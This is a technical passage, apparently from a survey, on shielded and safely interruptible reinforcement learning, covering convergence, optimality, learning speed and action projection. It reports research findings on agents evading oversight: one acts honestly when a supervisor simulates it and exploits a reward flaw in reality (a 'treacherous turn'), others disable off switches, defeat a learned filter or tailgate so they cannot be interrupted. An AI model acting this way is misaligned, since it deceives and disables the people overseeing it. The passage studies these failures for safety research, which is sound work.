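Empirical Sarsa accounts for the shield's effect on future actions but not on the current one. The next value in its target reflects what the shield will do later, so the agent avoids states where it expects overrides to lower its return. But it picks its current action by comparing $Q(s,a)$ across actions as if each one would reach the environment, so once it is in a state with a shield, it still proposes the blocked action. The SAC variant in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* uses the same kind of target, passing the next proposal through the filter before valuing it.

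Langlois and Everitt also separate two incentives. An agent has an *adversarial state incentive* if it gains by steering towards states where overrides restrict it less, for instance by disabling an off switch. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it gains by choosing actions that don't trigger the override, or by having a policy that looks harmless to an inspector. Reward maximisation creates both incentives, the empirical policy value creates only the state incentive, and the other two objectives create neither. The word "adversarial" can mislead, because the definitions also cover a car that learns to brake early so that its shield never has to.

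One theorem gives conditions under which all three table-based algorithms converge. It applies to any update that moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $R+\gamma Q(S',A')$, where some rule picks $A'$. The table converges to the solution of the equation for that rule if the solution exists, the rule itself converges, the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

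Empirical Sarsa may have no solution. Langlois and Everitt describe a state with three actions, in which action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor changes action 3 to action 2, but only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. Action 3 looks better than action 1 until the policy becomes certain to pick it. Its value then drops to −0.8 and the agent should switch away, so no policy is stable.

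### Experiments with a supervisor, an off switch and whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in an environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Honest completion earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. In reality, however, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy and aborts the real task if the simulated agent exploits the flaw. An aborted task earns −3.

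For each algorithm, all 100 training runs ended with the same policy. The last column of the table shows the expected reward per episode, calculated from the environment's rules.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
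| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task honestly would earn 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa started with this behaviour because of how the program broke ties, then learned a policy that earned much less. Their tables correctly recorded that exploiting earns 3 when it succeeds, but their targets didn't account for how rarely it succeeded. Empirical Sarsa learned that reality usually ends in an abort and stayed in simulation. It didn't learn to behave well in simulation because it can't connect its choice there with the supervisor's decision in reality.

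Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more data but found the policy with the highest reward. That policy behaves honestly in simulation but exploits the flaw in the reward function when it acts in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates until it can gain by stopping. They say the agents with the lowest reward are arguably preferable, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

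The two other environments come from Leike and colleagues. In Off-Switch, an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step and earns 50 at a goal. The direct path leads through a cell that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A button off the path disables the interruption. In Whisky-Gold, the agent earns 50 for reaching a gold coin and can pick up 5 more by drinking whisky on the way, but drinking makes 90% of its later actions random. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller whisky grid and biased the random actions away from the coin to make up for the shorter distance.

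| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

The designer wants an agent that leaves the off switch alone and doesn't drink the whisky ("no" in both columns), but none of the algorithms produces one. Q-learning doesn't account for the effects of being stopped or drunk, so its agent leaves the off switch alone but drinks the whisky. Virtual Sarsa's result on the off switch is less certain than the others because individual runs switched between the two strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that experiment.

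In an extra experiment, REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, matched none of the four objectives. The agent chooses among three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1, and the override favours whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the first action, for an expected reward of −0.46, and evolution strategies reached 0.55. REINFORCE eventually split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions, which earns −0.54. Langlois and Everitt leave this gap in the theory to future work. It matters for shielded agents because many of them use PPO, which is also a policy gradient method.

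### Strict shields break the exploration condition

The convergence theorems require the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often. A strict shield never lets an unsafe action through, so this condition fails for exactly the actions it blocks. It fails for the mask that Langlois and Everitt use as their introductory example of a MAMDP, if the table includes the blocked actions. They note that even if the policy explores randomly, the environment may never receive some actions.

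Orseau and Armstrong ran into the same difficulty, which is why their model contains $\theta_t$. Interrupting with certainty can prevent convergence, so $\theta_t$ must approach 1 without reaching it. One schedule they prove sufficient is $\theta_t(s)=1-c'/\sqrt{n_t(s)}$, where $n_t(s)$ counts the visits to a state and $c'$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $c'=1$, an interruption takes effect 90% of the time at the 100th visit and 99% of the time at the 10,000th. Over those 10,000 visits, the agent would keep control about 200 times. A smaller constant lowers this number, but the proof still requires the agent to carry out every action infinitely often. That may be tolerable if the risk is a robot getting wet in the rain, but not if it is a drone hitting a wall.

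The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight also sometimes let an agent act freely even though it preferred to exploit in simulation. During training, Q-learning chose a random action 10% of the time, and the supervisor simulated this noisy policy. With three actions available, an agent that prefers to exploit in simulation does so 93.3% of the time, so the supervisor let the real agent act freely on about one visit in 15. This meant the agent could learn that exploiting in reality earns 3. If the supervisor had stopped it every time, the Q-table would have had no data on that.

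Suppose the cart chooses whole-number speeds in task B, where the reward is the speed, with one-step episodes and the executed action recorded. Without such leaks, the entry for speed 4 converges to 4, and the entries for speeds 5 to 10 keep their starting values. If the table started at 0, the agent settles on proposing 4. If it started at 10, which designers sometimes do to encourage exploration, the agent keeps proposing speeds above 4 forever, and the shield has to correct it at nearly every step. Unlike the agent described by the theorem, a strictly shielded agent never learns that driving at 10 earns 10, and whether it seems to ignore the shield depends on the table's starting values.

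In longer tasks, the untested entries also distort the values of safe actions. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the task never ends, and the untested entries start at 100. Driving at 4 forever is worth $4/(1-0.9)=40$. But Q-learning's target for speed 4 is $4+0.9\times100=94$, because the maximum includes speeds the cart can never reach.

Using a mask to restrict the maximum in the Q-learning target to safe actions solves this. The algorithm is then ordinary Q-learning on a task with fewer actions, and it converges to the best policy that uses only safe actions. Unlike the Q-learning in the theorem, this version takes the shield into account, because a state in which the shield leaves only poor options now has a low value.

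### Recording the proposed action makes Q-learning adapt

The theorems also assume that the record contains the executed action. If the designer stores the proposed action instead, the shield becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning converges to the best policy for the environment and shield combined. The agent can then meet the exploration condition, because it can propose any action.

In Langlois and Everitt's whisky example, if the agent recorded the action it chose before the random replacement, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa would learn that drinking leads to wandering about, and would avoid it. They add that recording the chosen action works only if the override depends on the agent's policy in the current state. It wouldn't work for the supervisor in Simulation-Oversight, whose decision in reality depends on what the agent would do in simulation. Ordinary shields meet this requirement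 because they check the action the agent proposes in the current state.

The same distinction probably explains an experiment that seems to contradict Orseau and Armstrong. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) trained a Q-learning agent on a grid where it earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 point per step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes pressed a button that moved the agent away from the rewarding cell by remote control. When the interruptions began only after training, the agent never disabled the button and earned 5,655 points per trial. When they happened during training, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and return, and earned 9,945 points per trial, close to the 9,967 possible without interruptions. Q-learning would behave like this if its updates treated the forced moves as results of the agent's own actions, because the interruptions would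 then be part of the environment.

Riedl and Harrison's remedy was to connect the agent to a simulation while the button was pressed, so that it kept collecting simulated reward and lost no reward from the interruption. The agent then did not disable the button. In one layout, though, an agent that went straight back to the real grid learned to disable the button every time, because it had to spend steps walking back to its cell. Riedl and Harrison tested only grids, which are easy to simulate exactly.

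### Neural networks and several agents

The proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and it often changes the target as well. Many implementations use *n-step returns*, which add up several observed rewards before relying on an estimate:

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\gamma^3\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+3},a').$$

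The rewards $r_{t+1}$ and $r_{t+2}$ follow actions that the shield may have changed, so the target now partly reflects the shield. Leike and colleagues saw this with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, which quickly learned to avoid the whisky when it used three-step returns. They switched to one-step returns because they wanted a purely off-policy agent. A designer who relies on Q-learning to ignore interventions could lose that property by changing the number of steps in the return, which may seem like a minor setting.

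When several agents learn together, there is another problem: each agent can learn from the interruptions of the others. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, the passenger in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't dare brake when the car behind is too close. The car behind therefore learns to tailgate, although nobody has ever interrupted it, and Adam can no longer brake when he needs to.

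The original definition of safe interruptibility refers to an optimal policy, but an agent has no optimal policy of its own when its results depend on what other agents do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that interruptions leave enough exploration and don't affect how the Q-values change after a given state and action. Q-learning agents can meet this requirement if they observe everyone's actions and learn values for combinations of actions, but not if they record only their own. In the counterexample, two agents each receive a reward of 1 if they pick the same option and 0 otherwise. When interruptions push one agent towards option 1, the other is rewarded less often for option 0 and can't tell why.

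El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these independent agents can meet the requirement if they receive a signal whenever any of them has been interrupted and delete those steps from their data. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted steps is likely to introduce another bias. The proof avoids this bias because it assumes that interruptions don't always take effect, so the agents still see every combination of actions. With a strict shield, deleting the overridden steps would leave no data on unsafe proposals. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, and expect that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions lead to.

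### Whether an agent should adapt

An agent whose learning algorithm ignores the shield has no reason to work around it. It doesn't disable the off switch or behave differently when a supervisor is simulating it. Agents that adapt to the shield can find weaknesses that nobody planned for. Langlois and Everitt mention that an agent trained by Saunders and colleagues (2017) learned to defeat a learned action filter.

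However, an agent that ignores its shield keeps proposing actions that the shield blocks. In Simulation-Oversight, Q-learning scored 4.4 points less per episode than honest behaviour because of this. The shield also has to work every time, because the agent does nothing to avoid situations where it needs the shield. *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the MAMDP as a causal graph, notes that ignoring how the overrides work is generally suboptimal for the agent.

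The better choice depends on whether the agent can influence the shield. An agent can't influence a shield that computes safe actions from a correct physical model, and if that shield stays on permanently, its interventions are part of the task. An agent that adapts to it will mostly learn to slow down earlier or take another route. The risk is that the agent also learns of any places where the model is wrong, if driving there earns more reward. A human supervisor or a learned filter is much easier to influence, and people often intervene for reasons unrelated to the task, as with the robot in the rain. In those cases, the argument for an agent that doesn't adapt is stronger.

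A designer can treat some overrides differently from others. Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm could behave correctly with both the off switch and the whisky if the designer decided which one counts as an action modification and which as part of the environment. An agent could then record the executed action when a person interrupts it and the proposed action when its permanent shield overrides it. This suits an off-policy method with one-step targets. With PPO, the human interruptions would bring back the bias caused by storing executed actions.

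## Learning speed and the best policy a shielded agent can reach

A shield can prevent an agent from reaching the best safe policy, and it can also change how much training the agent needs to find a good one. A shield that blocks too much lowers the highest return the agent can achieve, but the agent may still learn faster because it spends less of its training crashing.

### When the best safe policy stays within reach

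Alshiekh and colleagues' convergence argument doesn't show how a shielded agent's policy compares with the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the agent can match the best safe policy if its shield is a "perfect safety filter" (the paper's term).

Their definition starts from a set of failure states that the system must never enter. The set $\Omega^*$ contains every state from which some policy is certain to avoid failure forever, like the winning region of the original shield. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in $\Omega^*$. The filter turns a proposed action $a$ into an executed action $\phi(s,a)$, and it is perfect if it only executes safe actions and never changes a safe proposal. A perfect filter may replace an unsafe proposal with any safe action, so it can use projection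 or a fixed failsafe action that is safe in every state.

The theorem assumes that such a filter exists, that $\Omega^*$ isn't empty and that every training episode starts inside it. Rewards must have a limit, and the rewards, the transition probabilities and the filter must stay the same over time. There are also some technical conditions on the state and action spaces. Three results follow:

- The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the algorithm proposes.
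- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered system.
- A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered system is, when it runs with the filter, within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The last result follows from the Bellman equation for the filtered system,

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,V(s')\Big],$$

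where $s'$ is the state that follows the executed action. As $a$ runs through all possible proposals, $\phi(s,a)$ runs through exactly the safe actions, because the filter outputs nothing else and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The maximum over all proposals therefore equals the maximum over safe actions, which gives the Bellman equation for the best safe policy. With $\gamma<1$ the equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

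This compares the shielded agent with the best *safe* policy. In task B, an unshielded cart could earn 10 per step by speeding, but a cart cannot earn that much under any shield that enforces the limit.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the best policy. Oh and colleagues note that convergence carries over only if the algorithm's other conditions still hold, such as sufficient exploration in the filtered system. In task A, for example, a gradient method that starts at 8 may never leave the flat stretch.

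The assumption that $\Omega^*$ isn't empty rules out some realistic problems. If every action carries some chance of failure, however small, $\Omega^*$ contains no states. Shields that allow actions up to a risk threshold are meant for such problems, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

### What an over-cautious shield costs

Perfect filters are hard to build. According to Oh and colleagues, computing one exactly by dynamic programming doesn't scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Most designers therefore settle for a shield that also blocks some safe actions.

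The loss in reward depends on whether the best safe policy needs the blocked actions. If the cart's shield capped its speed at 3.5 instead of 4, the agent would lose nothing in task A, where the best speed is 3, and 0.5 per step in task B. With a cap of 2, it would lose 1 per step in task A and 2 per step in task B.

There is a simple limit on the total loss. Let $Q^*$ be the Q-function of the best safe policy, and suppose that in every state the best action the cautious shield allows is at most $\delta$ worse than the best safe action, as measured by $Q^*$. An agent that always takes the best allowed action loses at most $\delta$ at each step, so its total loss is at most

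$$\delta+\gamma\delta+\gamma^2\delta+\dots=\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

In task B with a cap of 2 and $\gamma=0.9$, $\delta$ is 2 and the limit is 20. The actual loss is also 20, since driving at 4 forever is worth 40 and driving at 2 is worth 20. But $\delta$ can be large even when the shield blocks just one action. If that action is the only way through a narrow passage to the goal, its $Q^*$ value includes all the reward the agent would have earned on the other side.

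The settings of a control barrier function can make the best policy an agent can reach slower. Suppose a cart can drive at up to 10 metres per second and stop instantly, and has to get from 4 metres to half a metre from a wall. Without a filter this takes 0.35 seconds. With the condition $v\le d$, the cart has to keep slowing down as it approaches and needs 2.08 seconds. If the designer chooses $\alpha(h)=5h$, the condition becomes $v\le 5d$ and the trip takes 0.48 seconds. Both filters keep this idealised cart from hitting the wall, but a real cart needs time to brake, so a designer can't raise the speed limit freely.

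### The nearest safe action may not be the best one

Even a perfect shield can reduce the agent's return if the learning algorithm doesn't account for it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows this for Q-learning. If the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value and the shield projects it onto the safe set, the executed action may not be the safe action with the highest Q-value.

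Suppose an agent sets two pumps that fill a tank. The first pump has setting $x$ and delivers twice as much water per unit as the second, which has setting $y$, so the total flow is $2x+y$. The ideal flow is 6, and the first pump works best at a setting of 2. Each episode lasts one step, so the Q-function is just the reward:

$$Q(x,y)=10-(x-2)^2-(2x+y-6)^2.$$

The first pump overheats above a setting of 1, so the shield requires $x\le1$.

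| Action | Settings $(x,y)$ | Flow | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action without the limit | (2, 2) | 6 | 10 |
| Closest safe action | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 |
| Best safe action | (1, 4) | 6 | 9 |

Projection turns the first pump down and leaves the second unchanged, because changing the second would move the action further from the proposed one. The flow then drops to 4. The best safe action turns the second pump up to compensate.

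The cart doesn't have this problem. It has only one action variable and its reward has a single peak, so if the peak lies above the limit, the closest safe speed is also the best one. With two variables, the best value of one can depend on the other.

More training may not correct the mistake. Suppose the algorithm records executed actions and the critic has learned the formula above exactly for $x\le1$. If the critic extrapolates the same formula beyond the limit, the agent keeps proposing (2, 2). Each time the shield overrides this proposal, the algorithm records that (1, 2) earned 5. The critic already predicts 5 for that action, so the new record doesn't change it, and the agent loses 4 points per episode indefinitely.

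Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't contradict this, because the algorithm in their filtered system learns the value of each *proposal*. In that system, the value of proposing (2, 2) would fall to 5, and the agent would switch to proposing (1, 4), which earns 9.

Gros and colleagues' remedy is to choose the highest-valued action from the safe set directly, without projecting anything. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if the Q-function is correct for safe actions, however wrong it is elsewhere. Q-learning must also restrict the maximum in its target to safe actions, while Sarsa needs no further change because the agent only executes actions chosen this way. The search is easy when there are a few discrete actions. With continuous actions and a neural critic, it becomes an optimisation problem at every step, and a solver may find only a local maximum. (Policy gradient methods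 need a different correction under projection.)

Pranger and Könighofer similarly suggest that a post-posed shield could replace an unsafe proposal with the safe action that has the highest Q-value. This rule changes as the agent learns, so if the algorithm records proposals, the combined environment keeps changing too, which breaks the assumption that the filter stays fixed. A Q-learning agent that records executed actions avoids this problem.

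### Why shielded agents often learn faster

Early in training, an agent acts almost at random. Suppose its goal is 20 steps away and one of the four actions at every step leads into a pit that ends the episode. A random agent survives all 20 steps with probability $(3/4)^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so it almost never sees the reward at the goal. A shield lets every episode continue. If the shield is a mask, it also leaves only three choices per step, so the agent is $(4/3)^{20}$, or about 315, times as likely to follow any given safe 20-step path by chance.

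The same protection also keeps the agent from experiencing failures. A strictly shielded agent never falls into a pit, so it can't learn the penalty from a fall as an unshielded agent would. Its critic can only extrapolate, as with the pumps.

A shield built from incomplete knowledge can also block the exploration that would improve it. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for a shield that starts with no model of the environment. The agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without restrictions. A program then builds a finite model from the recorded episodes and computes a shield from it, and repeats both steps after every further 1,000 episodes. During training, the shield treats actions with unknown effects as harmless. Tappler and colleagues propose that the final shield treat them as unsafe, which would have stopped the agent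 from exploring if applied during training.

The experiments used tabular Q-learning on 24 grids with slippery tiles. The agent earned 100 for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a pit, which ended the episode, and lost 0.5 per step. Each experiment ran for 30,000 episodes and had 30 repetitions.

The shield's benefit depended on the layout. In the "zigzag" grids, where the direct route runs over slippery tiles beside pits, the shield made almost no difference on the three smallest maps. On the fourth, the average return rose above zero after about 10,000 episodes with the shield and 15,000 without it. On the two largest, the unshielded agents still weren't reaching the goal consistently at the end of training. On the largest "wall" grid, the shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents still hadn't done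 so after 30,000. In the "slippery shortcuts" grids, shielded and unshielded agents learned equally well at every size, possibly because the pits were further from the best paths.

Shielded agents did worse in some respects on the zigzag grids. Their returns varied more between repetitions, and on the fourth map they took about 3,000 episodes to go from first reaching the goal to reaching it fairly consistently, compared with 1,000 for the unshielded agents. The variation may explain the slower improvement, because the average return rises gradually when runs start succeeding at different times.

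Part of the shield's advantage probably came from generalisation. The agent's table treats every tile separately, so the agent has to learn about each pit individually. The shield's model describes a tile by its terrain and by which neighbouring tiles are pits, so a fall in one place can improve its predictions for similar places. In the wall grids, the shield helped on the maps where this model had fewer states than the grid had tiles. A neural network could generalise in a similar way without a shield, so deep reinforcement learning agents might gain less from one.

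### Results with a ready-made shield

In Pranger and Könighofer's experiments, the shield has a complete model from the start. Their MiniGridSafe environments are small grids whose software generates the model automatically. They compared ordinary PPO with masked PPO, averaging five runs for each setting.

In one grid, the agent crosses slippery tiles near lava and has a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the tile. It earns 1 at the goal and loses 1 in the lava. Pranger and Könighofer tried shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Agents with either shield reached a high reward early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agents eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

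In the other grid, an adversary patrols between the agent and its goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for getting caught, and -0.01 for each step. The shield has a threshold of zero and assumes the adversary will do whatever is worst for the agent. The shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while the unshielded agents kept getting caught and their reward stayed low.

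If the adversary follows a fixed patrol route, as in Pranger and Könighofer's example, this shield is more cautious than it needs to be. The extra caution does little harm here. A slightly shorter route helps only an agent that finds the goal, and ten extra steps lower the total reward by only 0.1, while getting caught instead of reaching the goal lowers it by 2.

Oh and colleagues tested continuous control in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A small car had to drive past four pillars to a goal in one task and follow a circle as fast as possible inside a square boundary in the other. They trained SAC with each of two filters and without a filter, using five random seeds. One filter simulates the backup controller before allowing an action, and it prevented every violation in both tasks. The other relies on a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations,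 but fewer than unfiltered SAC.

On the circle task, the agents with the simulating filter learned much faster than the others and ended with a higher return. The filter only removes options, so an unfiltered agent could in principle have driven the same way, but it didn't find that policy within the 150,000 training steps. On the goal task, the filters made little difference to the return. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the car can often reach the goal by a direct route that is already safe.

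Comparisons like these leave out the effort of building the shield. Oh and colleagues trained the backup controller for 2 million simulated steps, many more than the 100,000 or 150,000 steps they allowed for each task. That training can serve several tasks, since the same filter works as long as the environment and the failure states don't change. In MiniGridSafe, the unshielded agent has to discover by trial and error what the shield's model already contains. Tappler and colleagues' comparison is fairer because their shield learns from the agent's own episodes, although a person still has to decide which features matter for safety.

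### When a shield lets agents take useful risks

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the agent benefits from having a shield as a backup. At each decision, the agent chooses a control input and how long to hold it before checking the system again. Longer intervals reduce sensing, computing and communication, but a pendulum can fall over during a long wait.

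The agent earns reward for keeping the system stable, plus a bonus for choosing long intervals. The shield predicts the system's tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the tilt would be too large, a standard feedback controller takes over and the interval drops to its minimum. The agent loses 100 points for each override and 1,000 for leaving the permitted range, which also ends the episode.

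Haroon and colleagues compared agents with this shield to agents with neither the override nor its penalty. They also trained agents with a "soft penalty", which subtracts reward whenever the prediction is too large but does not override the action. The table gives the average interval in seconds over three random seeds, using the best version of each agent saved during training.

| Task | With shield | Without shield | Soft penalty only | Steps with an override, shielded agents |
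|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.385 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.37% |
| Cart-pole | 0.308 | 0.167 | 0.149 | 0.04% |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.281 | 0.222 | 0.188 | 1.96% |

Without the shield, the intervals were shorter on all three tasks, by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, and the cart-pole and quadrotor strayed further from their targets. The override and its penalty were removed together, so this comparison doesn't show which of them mattered, but the soft-penalty agents' results suggest that a penalty alone isn't enough. Their intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than the shielded agents', and on the quadrotor the tilt exceeded the limit at 35% of steps.

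The trained agents rarely needed an override, so most of the shield's benefit probably came during training. An unshielded agent that waits too long at the wrong moment falls over and loses the rest of the episode, which can teach it to avoid long waits altogether. A shielded agent receives a smaller penalty and continues, so it can learn when a long wait is safe. Haroon and colleagues explain the result similarly, arguing that agents with only a soft penalty have to hedge.

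Training was unstable, however, and by the end the shielded agents' average interval had fallen to about 0.15 seconds on both the cart-pole and the quadrotor, with the shield overriding about 12% of their actions. The algorithm also mattered. These agents used DQN, while PPO reached about 0.09 seconds at best on the pendulum. Haroon and colleagues think off-policy methods such as DQN learn better from rare, large penalties because they can replay them.

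The benefit didn't fully carry over to a SAC-trained quadrotor that moves in three dimensions. The average interval was 0.302 seconds with the shield and about 0.310 without it, although the unshielded quadrotor's roll was about twice as large. A soft penalty worked just as well as the shield there, with intervals of about 0.31 seconds and no violations.

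## How projecting actions removes the learning signal

Most learning algorithms for continuous actions estimate a slope, which is how much a small change to the proposed action would change the return. They then adjust the policy to increase the return. On the cart's flat stretch, projection makes this slope zero. With several action variables, projection usually removes only part of the slope, and the shape of the safe action set determines which part.

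With the safety constraints written out, projection is the optimisation problem

$$\Phi(s,a)=\arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac12\|\tilde a-a\|^2\quad\text{subject to } c(s,\tilde a)\le 0.$$

Here $\Phi(s,a)$ is the executed action and $c$ contains the constraints. If the safe action set is convex, meaning that every point on the straight line between any two safe actions is also safe, there is exactly one closest safe action.

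### Early safety layers

Two early designs applied this calculation to the output of a neural network policy. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) first trained a simulated two-joint robot arm to reach targets without a shield, using a penalty to discourage collisions with obstacles. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting pose instead of reaching for the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but the arm collided half as often at 200.

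Pham and colleagues' alternative was a layer that solves the projection with an iterative method. Every step is differentiable, so a learning algorithm can calculate how the executed action depends on the proposed one. They presented this mainly as a basis for future work. In their own training, they also penalised unsafe proposals.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided the iterative solver. They assume that a measured safety signal $z$, such as a temperature, responds roughly linearly to the action over one step:

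$$z(s')\approx z(s)+g(s)^\top a.$$

A neural network learns the sensitivities $g(s)$ in advance from recorded steps, which can come from random actions. If $C$ is the highest permitted value of the signal and at most one constraint matters at a time, the projection has a simple formula:

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top a+z(s)-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right),\qquad \tilde a=a-\lambda\, g(s).$$

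The numerator is how far the predicted signal exceeds its limit. For the cart, the signal is the speed itself, so $z(s)=0$, $g=1$ and $C=4$. If the proposed speed is 7, then $\lambda=3$ and the executed speed is 4.

Dalal and colleagues added this layer to DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, after collecting 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. They report that the agents never violated a constraint during training and learned faster than without the layer. The layer depends on the linear model being accurate and on the system being able to avoid danger within one or a few steps, so they left a small margin for inertia.

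### Two ways to train with a projection

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of training an agent whose actions a shield projects.

In *safe environment RL*, the projection is part of the environment, and the critic learns $Q^E(s,a)$, the value of each proposed action. In *safe policy RL*, the projection is the last layer of the policy. The critic learns $Q^P(s,\tilde a)$, the value of each executed action, and the algorithm calculates gradients through the projection. Choosing between these approaches is like choosing whether to record the proposed or the executed action, except that safe policy RL also uses the mathematical relationship between the two actions.

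The difference is easiest to see with a *deterministic* policy $\mu_\theta(s)$, which outputs one action per state and has adjustable parameters $\theta$. DDPG and TD3 both train such policies. In safe environment RL, the gradient of the return is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,\nabla_a Q^E(s,a)\big].$$

The second factor shows how the critic's value changes with the proposal, and the first shows how to change the parameters to move the proposal that way. In safe policy RL, there is a third factor:

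$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta(s)\,M(s,a)\,\nabla_{\tilde a} Q^P(s,\tilde a)\big].$$

$M$ is the *Jacobian* of the projection, a matrix that shows how much each part of the executed action changes when each part of the proposal changes.

### Action aliasing and the flat critic

To explain action aliasing, Markgraf and colleagues describe exactly which proposals lead to the same executed action. At a point $b$ on the boundary of the safe action set, the *normal cone* contains all directions that lead straight away from the set:

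$$N(b)=\{n:\ n^\top(\tilde a-b)\le 0\ \text{ for every safe action } \tilde a\}.$$

On a smooth part of the boundary, the only such direction is the one perpendicular to it. At a corner, there is a whole wedge of directions. The shield maps every proposal $b+\zeta n$, with $\zeta>0$ and $n$ in the normal cone, to $b$. These proposals lead to the same next state and the same expected reward, so

$$Q^E(s,b+\zeta n)=Q^E(s,b).$$

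An exact critic in safe environment RL is therefore flat along each of these lines. Its value can still change from one line to another, because each line leads to a different point on the boundary. If the action is a single number, as with the cart, all actions above the limit lie on the same line, so the critic is flat everywhere above the limit.

As an illustration, Markgraf and colleagues fixed one state of a simulated quadrotor with two thrusts and trained a critic on random actions. They then moved a single proposal up the critic's slope for 50 steps. The best action was safe, and the proposal reached it without a shield. With the projection in the environment, the proposal stayed outside the safe set, and projecting it wouldn't have produced the best action. Safe policy RL avoids the flat critic because its critic only evaluates safe actions. However, the proposal still didn't improve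 in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, because the Jacobian removes that part of the signal.

### How the Jacobian loses a direction

Suppose a robot has two motors with settings $a_1$ and $a_2$ and a shared power limit $3a_1+4a_2\le10$. Dividing by 5 turns this into $n^\top a\le 2$, where $n=(0.6,\,0.8)$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the boundary. An unsafe proposal exceeds the limit by $n^\top a-2$, and the shield moves it straight back by that distance:

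$$\tilde a=a-(n^\top a-2)\,n.$$

Differentiating with respect to $a$ gives the Jacobian

$$M=I-nn^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $n$ gives $n-n(n^\top n)=0, $ so any signal perpendicular to the boundary disappears, while a signal along the boundary stays the same. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it preserves, and here it drops from 2 to 1.

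If the robot proposes $(5,5)$, it exceeds the limit by 5 and the shield executes $(2,1)$. Let each episode last one step, with reward $-(\tilde a_1-1)^2-\tilde a_2^2$. The best action is then $(1,0)$, well within the power limit. At $(2,1)$ the gradient of the reward is $(-2,-2)$, so the agent should turn both motors down. This gradient has two parts:

| Part of the gradient | Value | After multiplying by $M$ |
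|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular to the boundary | (−1.68, −2.24) | (0, 0) |
| Along the boundary | (−0.32, 0.24) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Total | (−2, −2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |

Only the small part is left, and it turns the second motor *up*. With repeated updates, the executed action moves along the boundary and stops at $(1.84,\,1.12)$, the boundary point closest to the best action. The reward has improved only from −2 to −1.96, although a reward of 0 is available. The proposed action is still 5 units beyond the limit.

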